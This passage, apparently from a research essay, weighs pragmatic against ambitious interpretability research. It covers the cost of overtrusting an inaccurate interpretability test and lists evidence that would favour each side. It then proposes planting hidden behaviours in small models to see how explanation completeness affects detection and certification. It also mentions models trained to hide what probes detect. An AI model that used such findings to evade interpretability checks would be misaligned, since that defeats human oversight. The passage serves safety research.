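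Barez and colleagues also list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of this research. Both sides' curves start at zero and rise, so neither shows that partial understanding can have negative value if people overestimate it. Suppose the developer with the 10 percent prior believes an interpretability test is right 90 percent of the time, but it is right only 60 percent of the time. The developer then releases models that pass, and does 0.26 worse on average than if it held every model back. This loss disappears only once the test's true accuracy reaches 69 percent.

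### Observations that would favour each side

A failure on a practical task does little to settle the dispute, because both sides can expect an unfinished tool to fail sometimes. Other observations would be more informative. These would favour the pragmatic side:

- Small improvements in how much of a model researchers can explain bring small but steady improvements in finding hidden behaviours.
- Simple tools such as probes and steering vectors keep working on more capable models, including models whose training gave them a reason to hide what the tools detect.
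- Researchers come to understand a small model almost completely, and this lets them do nothing useful that they couldn't already do with simpler methods.

These would favour the ambitious side:

- Success in finding hidden behaviours stays near the level that conversation alone achieves, then rises sharply once researchers can explain most of the model.
- Simple tools fail on a new generation of models, while detailed explanations of mechanisms still predict what those models will do.
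- Full explanations of small models make larger models much cheaper to explain, as Gao expects.

Researchers could look for the sharp rise now by planting a hidden behaviour in one of the small, simplified models whose circuits Gao's team can explain, then giving investigators explanations of 25, 50, 75, 90 or 99 percent of the relevant circuit. The researchers would control how complete each explanation is, whereas auditing experiments such as AuditBench compare tools whose completeness is unknown. They should run the experiment once with investigators who have to find a problem and once with investigators who have to certify that a model has none, using both clean and altered models. The results could support the pragmatic side on finding problems and the ambitious side on certifying their absence.
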